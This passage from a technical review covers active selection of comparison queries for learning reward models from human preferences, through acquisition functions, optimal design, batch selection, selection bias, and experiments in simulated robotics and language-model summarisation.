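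$$H(\bar p)=-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p)$$

Choosing the pair whose predicted label has the highest entropy requires only one reward model, but it can't distinguish a known tie from a preference that is still uncertain. Suppose every model in a group predicts a 0.5 probability that the first option in pair A is preferred, while for pair B half the models predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both averages are 0.5, so both pairs get the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but only a label on pair B would help show which models are right.

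Measuring disagreement solves this problem. The variance of the forecasts, $\frac1K\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2$, is 0 for pair A and 0.16 for pair B. According to Zhou and Biyik, this is the most common uncertainty-based acquisition function, and it is popular with neural networks because it requires only an ensemble.

Expected information gain measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward function:

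$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the annotator's answer and the second is the aleatoric part, so their difference, the gain, is the epistemic part. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for pair A and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for pair B.

Volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues used in their driving simulator, starts from a similar idea but can choose uninformative questions. Each candidate reward function has a weight. After an answer, the algorithm multiplies each weight by the probability that the function gave to that answer, so functions that predicted it badly lose most of their weight. The rule picks the question with the largest expected fall in total weight. With two options, the expected fall is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which depends only on the average forecast $\bar p$, so the rule ranks pairs exactly as the least-confident rule does.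 For pair A, every function loses half its weight, so the total falls by half, but the relative weights stay the same and the algorithm learns nothing.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question with two identical options achieves the best possible score under volume removal. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best question usually gets stuck before it finds this useless one.

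The table adds two pairs on which variance and information gain differ.

| Acquisition function | A: all 0.5 | B: half 0.9, half 0.1 | C: half 0.7, half 0.3 | D: half 0.99, half 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average forecast | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Expected volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Variance across models | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.17 bits |

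The forecasts for pair C are further apart than those for pair D, so C has the higher variance. But a loss for option 1 in pair D is 35 times as likely under the models that forecast 0.65 as under those that forecast 0.99. Information gain accounts for this rare but decisive result.

These rules look only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard. For information gain, Bıyık and colleagues prove that choosing greedily from a finite pool gathers at least 63% of the information in the best sequence of the same length. Choosing three times as many questions this way gathers at least 95% of the information in that sequence. The proof does not account for errors in estimating the gain from a sample of models.

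### Optimal design

Statisticians developed methods for choosing experiments long before anyone trained reward models, and these methods suit a linear head. Let $M$ be the Fisher information of the labels so far plus $\lambda I$. The inverse of $M$ is the covariance of the weights under the Laplace approximation.

D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of $M$ as large as possible. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the fitted ones, and a larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid. Adding a comparison with feature difference $z$ and forecast $p$ multiplies the determinant by

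$$1+p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ favours close contests, and $z^\top M^{-1}z$, the variance of the estimated margin, favours kinds of pairs that the labels haven't covered.

In the earlier example with two features, truth and length, the learner has 100 labels on pairs where the true answer is also the longer one. One more label on such a pair raises the determinant by 1%, while a label on a short true answer against a long false one raises it by 50%. If the distribution of plausible weights is roughly normal, the expected information gain is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the determinant grows, which is about 0.007 bits for the first label and 0.29 bits for the second. D-optimality can therefore be used in place of information gain to avoid sampling many models.

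In *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), selecting a batch of comparisons by mutual information (another name for expected information gain) or by a different criterion based on Fisher information took 100 to 1,000 times as long as greedy D-optimal selection.

G-optimal design instead minimises the largest variance among the margins that the engineer wants to predict. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which shows that a D-optimal design is also G-optimal if all answers are equally noisy and the engineer can divide the labels among the pairs in any proportions. But comparisons aren't equally noisy, and *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that a design which leaves out $p(1-p)$ isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

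Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to the last layer of a neural network and retrain the whole network after each batch. In a two-dimensional test, the D-optimal rule often selected pairs that joined many points to a single anchor point, while the least-confident rule selected pairs with similar rewards. Like an ensemble of small heads, the method can't detect differences between answers that the last layer's features don't capture.

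### Why a near-tie isn't always the best question

If two pairs have feature differences of the same size, the pair whose predicted preference probability is nearer 50% is more informative. But an algorithm that can also choose the size of the difference may learn more from a pair whose probability is further from 50%.

Suppose a robot's reward is $\theta$ times its speed, and the algorithm can show an annotator any two speeds. If they differ by $x$, the Fisher information about $\theta$ is

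$$x^2p(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma(\theta x)$$

A larger difference raises $x^2$ but makes the answer more predictable, which lowers $p(1-p)$. The product $x^2p(1-p)$ peaks where $\theta x(2p-1)=2$, which gives a margin $\theta x$ of about 2.40 and a 92% chance that the better option wins. Information about the reward's scale peaks at the same values.

Suppose $\theta$ is 1 per metre per second. Comparing speeds that differ by 0.4 m/s splits people about 60 to 40 and gives 0.04 units of information. A difference of 2.4 m/s gives 0.44 units, eleven times as much. When the difference is 6 m/s, the answer is almost certain, so the information falls to 0.09 units.

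Finding the best difference requires knowing $\theta$, which the algorithm is still learning. If the true $\theta$ is twice the estimate, the difference chosen using that estimate gives less than half of the information available from the best one. Early questions should therefore allow for a range of values of $\theta$, as expected information gain does by averaging over models.

### Looking for the best answer

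Duelling-bandit algorithms look for the best of several options by comparing them in pairs. They don't need an accurate reward estimate for every option, so they can stop comparing poor ones. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses three of these algorithms to choose which two answers to a prompt an annotator should compare.

Suppose answer X has an estimated reward of 2.0 ± 0.3, Y has 1.8 ± 0.8, and Z has 0 ± 2.0. The bounds on the rewards give bounds on each answer's chance of beating another:

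- InfoMax picks the pair whose highest and lowest plausible win probabilities are furthest apart. For Y against Z they are 99% and 27%, the widest range of the three pairs, so it asks about Y and Z.
- MaxMinLCB first picks the answer with the best worst case. X's lowest plausible chance against any rival is 29%, compared with 21% for Y and 1% for Z. It then pairs X with its most dangerous rival, which is Y.
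- Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions at random from those that fit the data and picks each one's favourite answer. It will usually choose X or Y, but occasionally a draw will favour Z.

InfoMax chooses a comparison that includes Z even though Z probably isn't the best answer. That is useful for learning the rewards in general but less useful for finding the best answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also tests rules that select pairs with large gaps in quality, which are meant for training policies directly on the chosen pairs.

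An algorithm that favours promising answers can still learn slowly if it compares the wrong ones. Li and Yan examine a method that trains its policy to favour answers that might be very good, then compares two answers drawn from that policy. In their example, one answer has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. If the method doesn't try the best answer early, it keeps favouring the other two because their rewards relative to the best one are uncertain. It then compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to the strength of the drift penalty. If that ratio is 10, the number is about 11,000.

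Li and Yan's remedy is to compare an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy. For a single prompt with a fixed set of answers, they prove that the total loss then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards and the problem's other parameters.

### What active selection can guarantee

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* proves that choosing comparisons at random can fail badly. Its example has $N$ prompts, two answers to each, and a reward with two weights. For every prompt but one, the better answer's features differ from the worse one's by (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights point exactly halfway between these two directions, so the better answer's reward is higher by the same margin on every prompt. That margin is ln($N$ − 1), large enough that annotators almost never choose the worse answer.

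With 10,000 prompts and 100 randomly chosen labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the odd prompt never comes up and every label is correct. The fitted weights then point along (1, 0). They rank the answers correctly for 9,999 prompts, but for the odd prompt they rank first the answer whose reward is 9.2 units lower.

The paper's active rule, APO, selects the prompt and pair of answers with the most uncertain margin. In this example, it would select the odd prompt by its second query, and one correct label there would make the fitted weights exactly right.

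How much this matters depends on the measure of success. The theorem uses the loss on the worst prompt, but random selection does very well on average, with a loss of less than 0.001 over all 10,000 prompts. The worst case is the better measure if the odd prompt represents a rare emergency, but perhaps not if it represents an obscure trivia question.

For APO, the paper proves that the worst-case loss after $T$ labels is at most of order

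$$d\,\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Here $d$ is the number of features and κ is $1/(p(1-p))$ for the most lopsided comparison that the assumptions allow. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward is linear in known features, and that the features and weights are bounded.

The two theorems together don't prove that APO beats random selection with the same number of labels. In the example, κ is about 100 million, so the upper bound is far too loose to be useful after 100 labels, even though APO would succeed. The case for APO with a realistic number of labels therefore rests on experiments.

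Zhao and Jun set a different goal, which is to predict the preferred answer correctly for every pair in the pool. Optimal design tries to narrow the uncertainty about the margins, but this goal requires only their signs. A margin known to lie between 2 and 6 needs no more labels, while one between −0.1 and 0.3 does. The difficulty of a problem is then

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(\theta^*\!\cdot z)^2},\qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_z\lambda_z\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top$$

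where $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels that goes to pair $z$ and $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector. The numerator is the variance of the estimated margin, and the denominator is the square of the true margin. With a single pair, $\rho^*$ is about 5 if the margin is 1 and about 400 if it is 0.1.

Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, their algorithm needs at most $\rho^*$ labels, up to constant and logarithmic factors, plus some further terms. They also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that meets the same goal. The leading terms of the two bounds match up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest margin. The result assumes a linear reward with the right features, a finite pool and no exact ties. The algorithm must also be given a lower limit on $p(1-p)$ for the pairs in the pool.

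The additional terms can dominate in practice. The number of labels needed for the algorithm's opening phase grows with the square of the number of features. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the formula gives more than a billion labels.

Zhao and Jun therefore offer a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{width of the confidence interval on either side}-|\text{estimated margin}|$$

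In a problem with $d$ separate pairs, where one margin is a small number $\varepsilon$ and the others are 1, the upper bound for the new rule is $d+1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, ignoring logarithms and constants. The bound for repeatedly asking about the most uncertain margin is $d/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the bounds are 200 and 10,000 labels. The new rule saves labels by concentrating on the one close pair. But people choose the better option in that pair only 52.5% of the time, so a policy that gets it wrong loses very little.

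### Choosing a whole batch

Annotators usually work in batches so that they don't have to wait for the model to retrain after every answer. The obvious approach is to send them the $B$ pairs with the highest scores, as the practical version of APO does, but these pairs may be near-copies of each other because similar pairs are informative for the same reasons.

In the earlier example, one label on pair B gives 0.53 bits. Two labels on B give 0.74 bits in total, not 1.06, because the second partly repeats the first. BatchBALD, one of the methods Shen and colleagues tested, accounts for this overlap by scoring the joint information of a batch.

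D-optimal design automatically spreads labels across unrelated trade-offs because it maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. Suppose ten labels are available for two such trade-offs, and the first label on either would multiply the determinant by 1.5. Using all ten on one trade-off multiplies the determinant by 6, while splitting them evenly multiplies it by 12.25.

Finding the best batch means searching an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues approximate the search by assuming that annotators label the whole pool, calculating each pair's marginal contribution to the determinant, and keeping the pairs that contribute most. A pair contributes little if the pool contains many others like it.

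*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) keeps the highest-scoring candidates and then narrows them to a batch. One of its methods groups similar candidates into clusters and takes a representative from each. Another, successive elimination, repeatedly discards the less informative of two candidates that are close together until the batch is the right size.

With smaller batches, the learner can use more of the earlier answers when choosing each question. Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, but found no clear trend for the other selection rules. Retraining their small network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent updates were practical, but they may not be with a large reward model.

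### Questions that people can't answer reliably

A comparison is useless if the annotator has to guess the answer, even if a reliable answer would be informative. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning its owner's preferred speed, which could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the range if the answer were reliable, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

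Expected information gain avoids questions that a person would struggle to answer, because it subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the person's preferences were known. Volume removal doesn't subtract this uncertainty. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), volume removal led to more wrong answers than information gain, especially early in training.

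This protection depends on an accurate model of the annotator. The Bradley–Terry model treats a comparison as hard only when the two rewards are close, but two long proofs can be hard to compare even when one is much better. Suppose pair B consists of two such proofs and annotators guess at random 30% of the time. The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 should then be 0.78 and 0.22, which lowers the information gain from 0.53 to 0.24 bits. An algorithm that doesn't account for guessing will overestimate the information gain from such pairs and may keep choosing them.

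Letting annotators answer "about equal" reduces guessing. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for the time it takes to answer or how often the person has seen similar questions. The algorithm stops when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Someone still has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of an annotator's time.

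The choice of annotator matters too. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair and the annotator together, so that a difficult medical comparison could go to a doctor and an easy one to anybody.

### What selection does to the data

Active selection produces an unrepresentative dataset. Surprisingly, this need not bias the fitted reward. The probability of the whole sequence of questions and answers is

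$$\prod_t P(\text{question}_t\mid\text{past data})\;P(\text{answer}_t\mid\text{question}_t,\theta)$$

If the algorithm chooses questions using only past data, the probability of each choice given that data doesn't depend on the reward model's weights, θ. These probabilities therefore don't affect which θ makes the data most probable, and engineers can fit the reward model in the usual way. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* proves that, under its assumptions, the fitted weights remain close to the true ones even though each question depends on earlier answers.

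The condition fails if the answer affects whether it enters the dataset. For example, if annotators skip pairs they feel unsure about, the remaining answers will make people look more certain than they are.

Ordinary margins of error can also be wrong when questions depend on earlier answers, even if the fitting method is valid. For example, if an algorithm stops asking about a response after two unlucky losses, nothing corrects the response's low estimate. Zhao and Jun's confidence bound doesn't apply to questions chosen this way, so their algorithm ends by repeating every question from its main phase and fits the final reward model only to the new answers. This doubles the number of questions for that phase.

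The more serious problem is that, when preferences are cyclic, the fitted reward depends on which pairs people compare. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this happens with any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. The abstract of *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* already noted that information-based selection criteria assume the set of hypotheses is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

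Suppose a reward model can only give length a positive or negative weight. In 80% of the pool, the longer answer wins 70% of the time. In the other 20%, both answers are too long, and the longer one wins only 30% of the time. If the length differences are the same throughout, the longer answer wins 62% of randomly chosen comparisons, so the fitted weight is positive. If an active learner takes 60% of its labels from this smaller group, the longer answer wins only 46% of the labeled comparisons, and the weight turns negative. The model then predicts the wrong winner for most of the pool.

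Weighting the labels can undo this. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ the weight

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the algorithm chose that item. Suppose the algorithm labels 100 of 1,000 pairs. If its first choice was five times as likely as under random selection, that label gets a weight of 0.28. If it was a fifth as likely, the label gets 4.6. The weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the population, provided that every remaining pair had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest score breaks this condition, but choosing at random some of the time restores it.

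Farquhar and colleagues found that weights that remove the bias from active selection helped in linear regression but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks, because the bias partly offset overfitting. A linear head with few features resembles their linear case, but one with thousands of features and only a few hundred labels may not.

Using a language model as the annotator adds another source of bias. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that a judge's errors may cancel out on a reference dataset but not on the pairs the active learner selects. If a judge overstates people's preference for longer answers by ten percentage points on half the reference pairs and understates it by ten on the other half, the average error is zero. If the active learner takes 80% of its pairs from the first half, the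 judge overstates the preference by six points on average. Du and colleagues therefore model the judge's bias and choose pairs that help separate it from the human reward.

Selection also distorts calibration measurements, so engineers need a separate test set of randomly chosen comparisons. In the earlier example with 100 comparisons, a least-confident rule with a budget of 40 labels would select the 40 accurate predictions of 60% and none of the overconfident predictions of 90%. The measured calibration error would be zero instead of 0.06, and a temperature fitted to those labels would be 1, which would leave the overconfidence uncorrected.

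## Does active querying save labels in simulated control and robotics?

An active learner saves labels if it reaches the same quality with fewer answers than a learner that picks questions at random. Simulated control is convenient for testing this because the simulator already contains a reward function. A program can use that function to answer thousands of comparisons without human labelers, and researchers can check the learned reward against it. Tests with people are rarer, and most lack a comparison group that answers randomly chosen questions.

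### Driving rewards with a few features

The early successes involved rewards with only a few hand-designed features. The algorithm of Sadigh and colleagues constructed its comparisons instead of picking them from a pool. It searched for two trajectories that a simulated car could drive and whose comparison would remove the most volume. It found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their comparisons or didn't construct them.

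Random questions do badly in simulated control and robotics because many of them are redundant, according to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024). Ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated car and 150 about a robot that tosses objects into baskets. An algorithm chose the questions in batches of ten. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. Nobody answered random questions, so it is unclear how many of them the same people would have needed.

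Bıyık and colleagues compared two active rules, information gain and volume removal. They simulated annotators with 100 random reward functions on four tasks and let each rule choose from 500,000 candidate questions. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. Its questions also led to far fewer wrong answers than those of volume removal, and slightly fewer than random questions. They measured success by the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. This angle doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, so it can't show whether the predicted probabilities are right.

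They then tested the two rules on people, 15 with the simulated car and tossing robot and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. On all three tasks, people found the information-gain questions easier. For the car and the tossing robot, participants also watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain.

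This is good evidence that information gain beats volume removal, but again there was no comparison group given random queries. Participants ranked the features before they started, to encourage consistent answers, so their choices were probably less noisy than usual.

### Mixed results with neural networks

Neural reward models have no short list of features, and their uncertainty is harder to estimate. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks. They sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the networks' predictions varied most. To test this rule, they replaced it with random selection and changed nothing else. A program labeled 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

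On some tasks, active querying made performance worse. The paper calls its rule for choosing queries a crude approximation and suggests choosing them by the expected value of the information they would provide. Each result averages only five runs for robotics and three for Atari, so small differences on a single task could be due to chance.

Three networks are also too few to measure disagreement well. If the predictions of all plausible models were normally distributed, a variance calculated from three of them would have a standard error of 100% of the true value, compared with 14% for 100 models. With three networks, a rule that keeps the top tenth of candidates will therefore select many pairs whose variance looks high by chance.

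A program that always answers correctly also makes the problem easier than it is with people. For *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated annotators with one human weakness each. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one chooses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and one gives the most weight to the end of a clip. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows good behaviour.

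In tests on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method often did badly when the annotator gave wrong answers, and label smoothing barely helped. Both methods chose their questions by disagreement throughout these tests, so the results can't show whether wrong answers hurt active querying more than random querying.

In a separate test of the selection rules, Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE to train a simulated four-legged robot ten times per rule. The robot walked better when pairs were chosen by ensemble disagreement, or by the entropy of a single model's prediction, than when they were chosen at random. Choosing a varied set of pairs did not improve walking over random choice, and it made selection slower.

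The uncertainty-based rules performed best even though they led to more ties when the annotator could declare them. A tie still teaches the reward model that two clips are about equally good. An annotator who always names a winner gives a tiny difference the same full-strength label as a large one, which pushes the clips' estimated rewards apart. This may be why, on the four-legged robot, the annotator who declared ties was more useful than the one who always named the better clip.

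Active querying helped less in a more recent experiment with *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers whose preferences conflict. LEMUR normally draws its comparisons at random, and choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large brought only a modest gain. The amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered much more.

That conclusion depends on counting labels rather than the time people spend labeling. Christiano and colleagues also found that longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. Once a clip was long enough for people to understand the situation, the time they needed to judge it grew roughly in proportion to its length, which experiments with simulated annotators don't capture.

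### PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik compared active and random querying for five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including their own method, PreferenceEKF, named after the extended Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track quantities such as a robot's position. The filter keeps a best guess and a covariance matrix, which together describe a normal distribution over possible positions, and updates both after each noisy measurement. PreferenceEKF estimates the reward model's weights in the same way, using each answer from the annotator as a measurement.

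The covariance matrix is the obstacle. The reward models in the main experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 5,377 weights, so its covariance matrix would have about 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF instead lets the weights vary in only 200 directions:

$$\theta=\theta_*+Az$$

Here $\theta$ holds all the weights, $\theta_*$ is a fixed starting point, and the columns of $A$ are the directions. The vector $z$ holds 200 numbers, so its covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries.

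To find the directions, the software trains the whole network on eight labelled comparisons. It takes 420 small steps, discards the first 20 and then saves the weights every second step. A singular value decomposition of these 200 snapshots gives the directions in which the weights moved most. Random directions work worse when there are few of them, but the gap closes as their number grows, and they need no initial labels.

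After each answer, the filter updates its best guess μ and its covariance Σ. For a single forecast $p$ with outcome $y$, the update is

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+K(y-p),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-Kh^\top\Sigma,\qquad K=\frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top\Sigma h+v}$$

where $h$ measures how strongly the forecast depends on each direction and $v$ is the assumed noise in the answers, set to 0.07. Suppose there is only one direction, its variance is 0.07, the forecast is 50% and $h$ is 0.5. Then $K$ is 0.4. If the first clip wins, the best guess moves by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the variance falls from 0.07 to 0.056. The filter doesn't need to look at earlier answers again because μ and Σ already summarise them.

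The filter is called "extended" because the forecasts depend nonlinearly on the weights. It approximates this relationship with a straight line near the current best guess, and repeats the approximation five times for each answer.

It also treats the noise in an answer as normally distributed, although an answer can only be 0 or 1. The filter therefore updates to reduce the squared difference between forecast and outcome (the Brier score) instead of the usual log loss, so its estimate changes little after a confident mistake. In the example, if the forecast had been 95% and the first clip had lost, the best guess would have moved by only 0.09. This helps when some labels are wrong, but it slows learning when a confident forecast is wrong.

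To choose a question, the software draws 100 values of $z$ from the normal distribution, turns each into a complete reward model and calculates the information gain for the candidate pairs.

### What active querying added

The main experiment used 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. The tasks include walking, hopping, twirling a pen with a robot hand, and navigating a maze. For each task, the pool held 150,000 pairs of 50-step clips. Every method started with eight labels and then made 60 queries. Zhou and Biyik repeated each experiment with 12 random seeds and measured the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out comparisons after every answer.

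A program generated the labels from the simulator's true reward using the Bradley–Terry formula, with noise that made about 5% to 15% of them wrong. The experiments compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC, which samples plausible final-layer weights with a long random walk.

The table shows how much active querying with information gain improved the average height of the log-likelihood curve.

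| Method | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Active querying clearly helped the ensemble and gave smaller gains with the Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC. It made no significant difference to PreferenceEKF or dropout. These results are averages over the whole run, so they can't be converted directly into a number of labels saved.

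The choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of questions. Active PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble. Combining the differences shows that, with random questions, PreferenceEKF scored about 0.16 higher than the ensemble, more than the 0.12 that the ensemble gained from active querying. PreferenceEKF with random questions also beat the active ensemble by about 0.04.

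Zhou and Biyik note that PreferenceEKF often started well ahead of the other methods, so part of its lead predated active querying. They suggest that it overfitted the eight initial labels less. It led active last-layer MCMC by only 0.01, which was not significant (p = 0.064). PreferenceEKF sampled more models than the other methods, but that doesn't explain its success, since it still came first when every method used five.

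Information gain was the only acquisition function that matched or beat random querying for all five methods. With disagreement or entropy, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC did no better than with random querying. PreferenceEKF did especially badly with disagreement on one of the pen tasks and one of the mazes. Switching from random querying to disagreement, the most common acquisition function for neural networks, could therefore reduce accuracy.

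Two smaller experiments used data other than simulated sensor readings. On recordings of real robot arms, where labels only marked successful attempts as better than failed ones, PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC performed best on average over three tasks. On three tasks with camera images, PreferenceEKF matched the ensemble. Active querying helped PreferenceEKF overall, though the benefit varied between tasks. The image experiments needed 150 initial labels instead of eight, so the model was already much better trained when the later questions began.

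### Speed and policy returns

PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage is speed. With active querying, it trained in 12 minutes, compared with nearly six hours for the Laplace approximation and 13 hours for last-layer MCMC. Active querying added about two of those 12 minutes. PreferenceEKF was about five times as fast as the ensemble. The other methods retrain after every answer, and when Zhou and Biyik reduced this retraining to match PreferenceEKF's computing budget, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences.

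The gains in log-likelihood did not lead to better policies. The researchers trained policies on the recorded data with the learned rewards, using five seeds per task. All the methods produced similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. Training on recorded data can be insensitive to the reward model. If the recordings show mostly expert behaviour, a policy can do well by imitating them, largely regardless of the reward.

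### Calibration on a walking task

Zhou and Biyik report calibration results for one task, a simulated two-legged walker, using three seeds and ten bins. An appendix lists the same results among the averages over all 12 tasks, but the caption names only the walker. PreferenceEKF had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the active ensemble.

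The preferred clip comes second in every test pair, so the ECE result is meaningful only if the researchers used the model's confidence in whichever clip it rated higher, rather than its predicted probability that the second clip was preferred. The reliability diagrams in the appendix cover only half of the probability range, which is consistent with using that confidence because it is never below 50%. However, the researchers attribute the missing half to every label being 1, which leaves some doubt about which calculation they used. The ensemble's better Brier score doesn't depend on this choice, but the evidence for it is limited to three seeds on one task.

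### Answers from people

Label counts from simulations can be too optimistic even when the method works. On the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human answers ranged from half as useful as a program's to equally useful, except on one task where they were clearly better. That comparison used active querying throughout. The few experiments that have compared active with random querying using human labels had much less encouraging results than the simulations.

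*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) compared choosing questions at random with choosing them by ensemble disagreement. Six people each answered 100 questions about a simulated maze. The ensemble retrained too slowly to choose questions while people waited, so the researchers collected all the answers first and let each method pick 15 of them. Random choice did slightly better than ensemble disagreement when the methods chose from one person's 100 answers, and slightly worse when they chose from all 600.

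The paper attributes the reversal to the size of the pool, because a larger pool has more informative questions to find. On the full set of simulated comparisons, which was far larger still, choosing queries by disagreement consistently beat choosing them at random. But the differences with human answers were small, and 15 labels on one maze are weak evidence.

Zhou and Biyik ran a larger test with crowd-sourced human labels for their 12 tasks, using five seeds per task. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and active querying didn't beat random querying with any of them. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences from one another, which a method designed for a single annotator can't represent.

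Disagreement between people is only one possible cause. The human annotators may also have made more mistakes than the simulated annotators, or judged the clips by something that the robot's sensor readings don't show. Having one person answer both active and random questions would help separate these explanations.

The synthetic labels avoid all of these problems. They come from one consistent reward function and the same Bradley–Terry formula that the learner uses to calculate information gain. The learner therefore has a nearly correct model of its annotator, which it probably didn't have for the crowd. The savings measured with synthetic labels are evidence about a single, consistent annotator whose errors follow the assumed formula, so engineers who collect labels from a crowd shouldn't expect the same savings.

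## Does active querying save labels for language models?

Text takes longer to judge than short clips of a robot, so each label saved would be worth more for language models. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, amount to more than four years of full-time work. Researchers report savings ranging from none to a tenfold reduction in labels.

### Human comparisons of summaries

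Gleave and Irving used comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts, from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. Their reward models had 417 million parameters. For each label, the software drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human answer only for the one that the selection rule scored highest. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels.

They tried three rules for choosing which pairs to label. The first picked the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50%. The second picked the pair on which an ensemble disagreed most, as Christiano and colleagues had done for robots. The third chose a member of the ensemble at random and picked the comparison that member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, no rule did significantly better than random choice on either Reddit posts or news articles.

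When Gleave and Irving trained a reward model of the same size on the full human dataset, its predictions matched only 61.8% of the test labels, compared with 50% for guessing. Even an excellent selection rule would probably have improved accuracy by only a few percentage points, which is hard to detect in five runs.

The ensemble's disagreement was also a poor guide to its error, although its average forecasts were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its forecasts as the true probabilities. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and compared each ensemble's disagreement about a pair with its error on that pair. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. A selection rule that relies on such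 an ensemble will request labels for many pairs that the model already predicts well.

Gleave and Irving add that their setup may understate the value of active querying. Their rules selected only from existing pairs, and pairs of newly written summaries might have been more informative.

### A hundred answers to choose from

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gave the selection rule far more pairs to choose from. Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, wrote 100 answers to each prompt, which make 4,950 possible pairs. The passive baseline sent the annotator two of these answers at random.

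The researchers simulated the annotator with a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. They sampled its preference labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. To test each learned reward model, they used it to pick the best of 100 answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, then used the simulator to compute the probability that the pick would be preferred to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

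Double Thompson sampling, which compares the highest-scoring answers under two randomly drawn reward functions, did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the performance that passive querying reached with 30,000. A rule that favoured answers with high predicted rewards but ignored uncertainty did much worse, so the gain didn't come only from comparing better answers.

Performance also depended on the query rule. Infomax, which in this study selects the pair whose forecasts vary most across the ensemble, did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses too many labels on answers already known to be poor.

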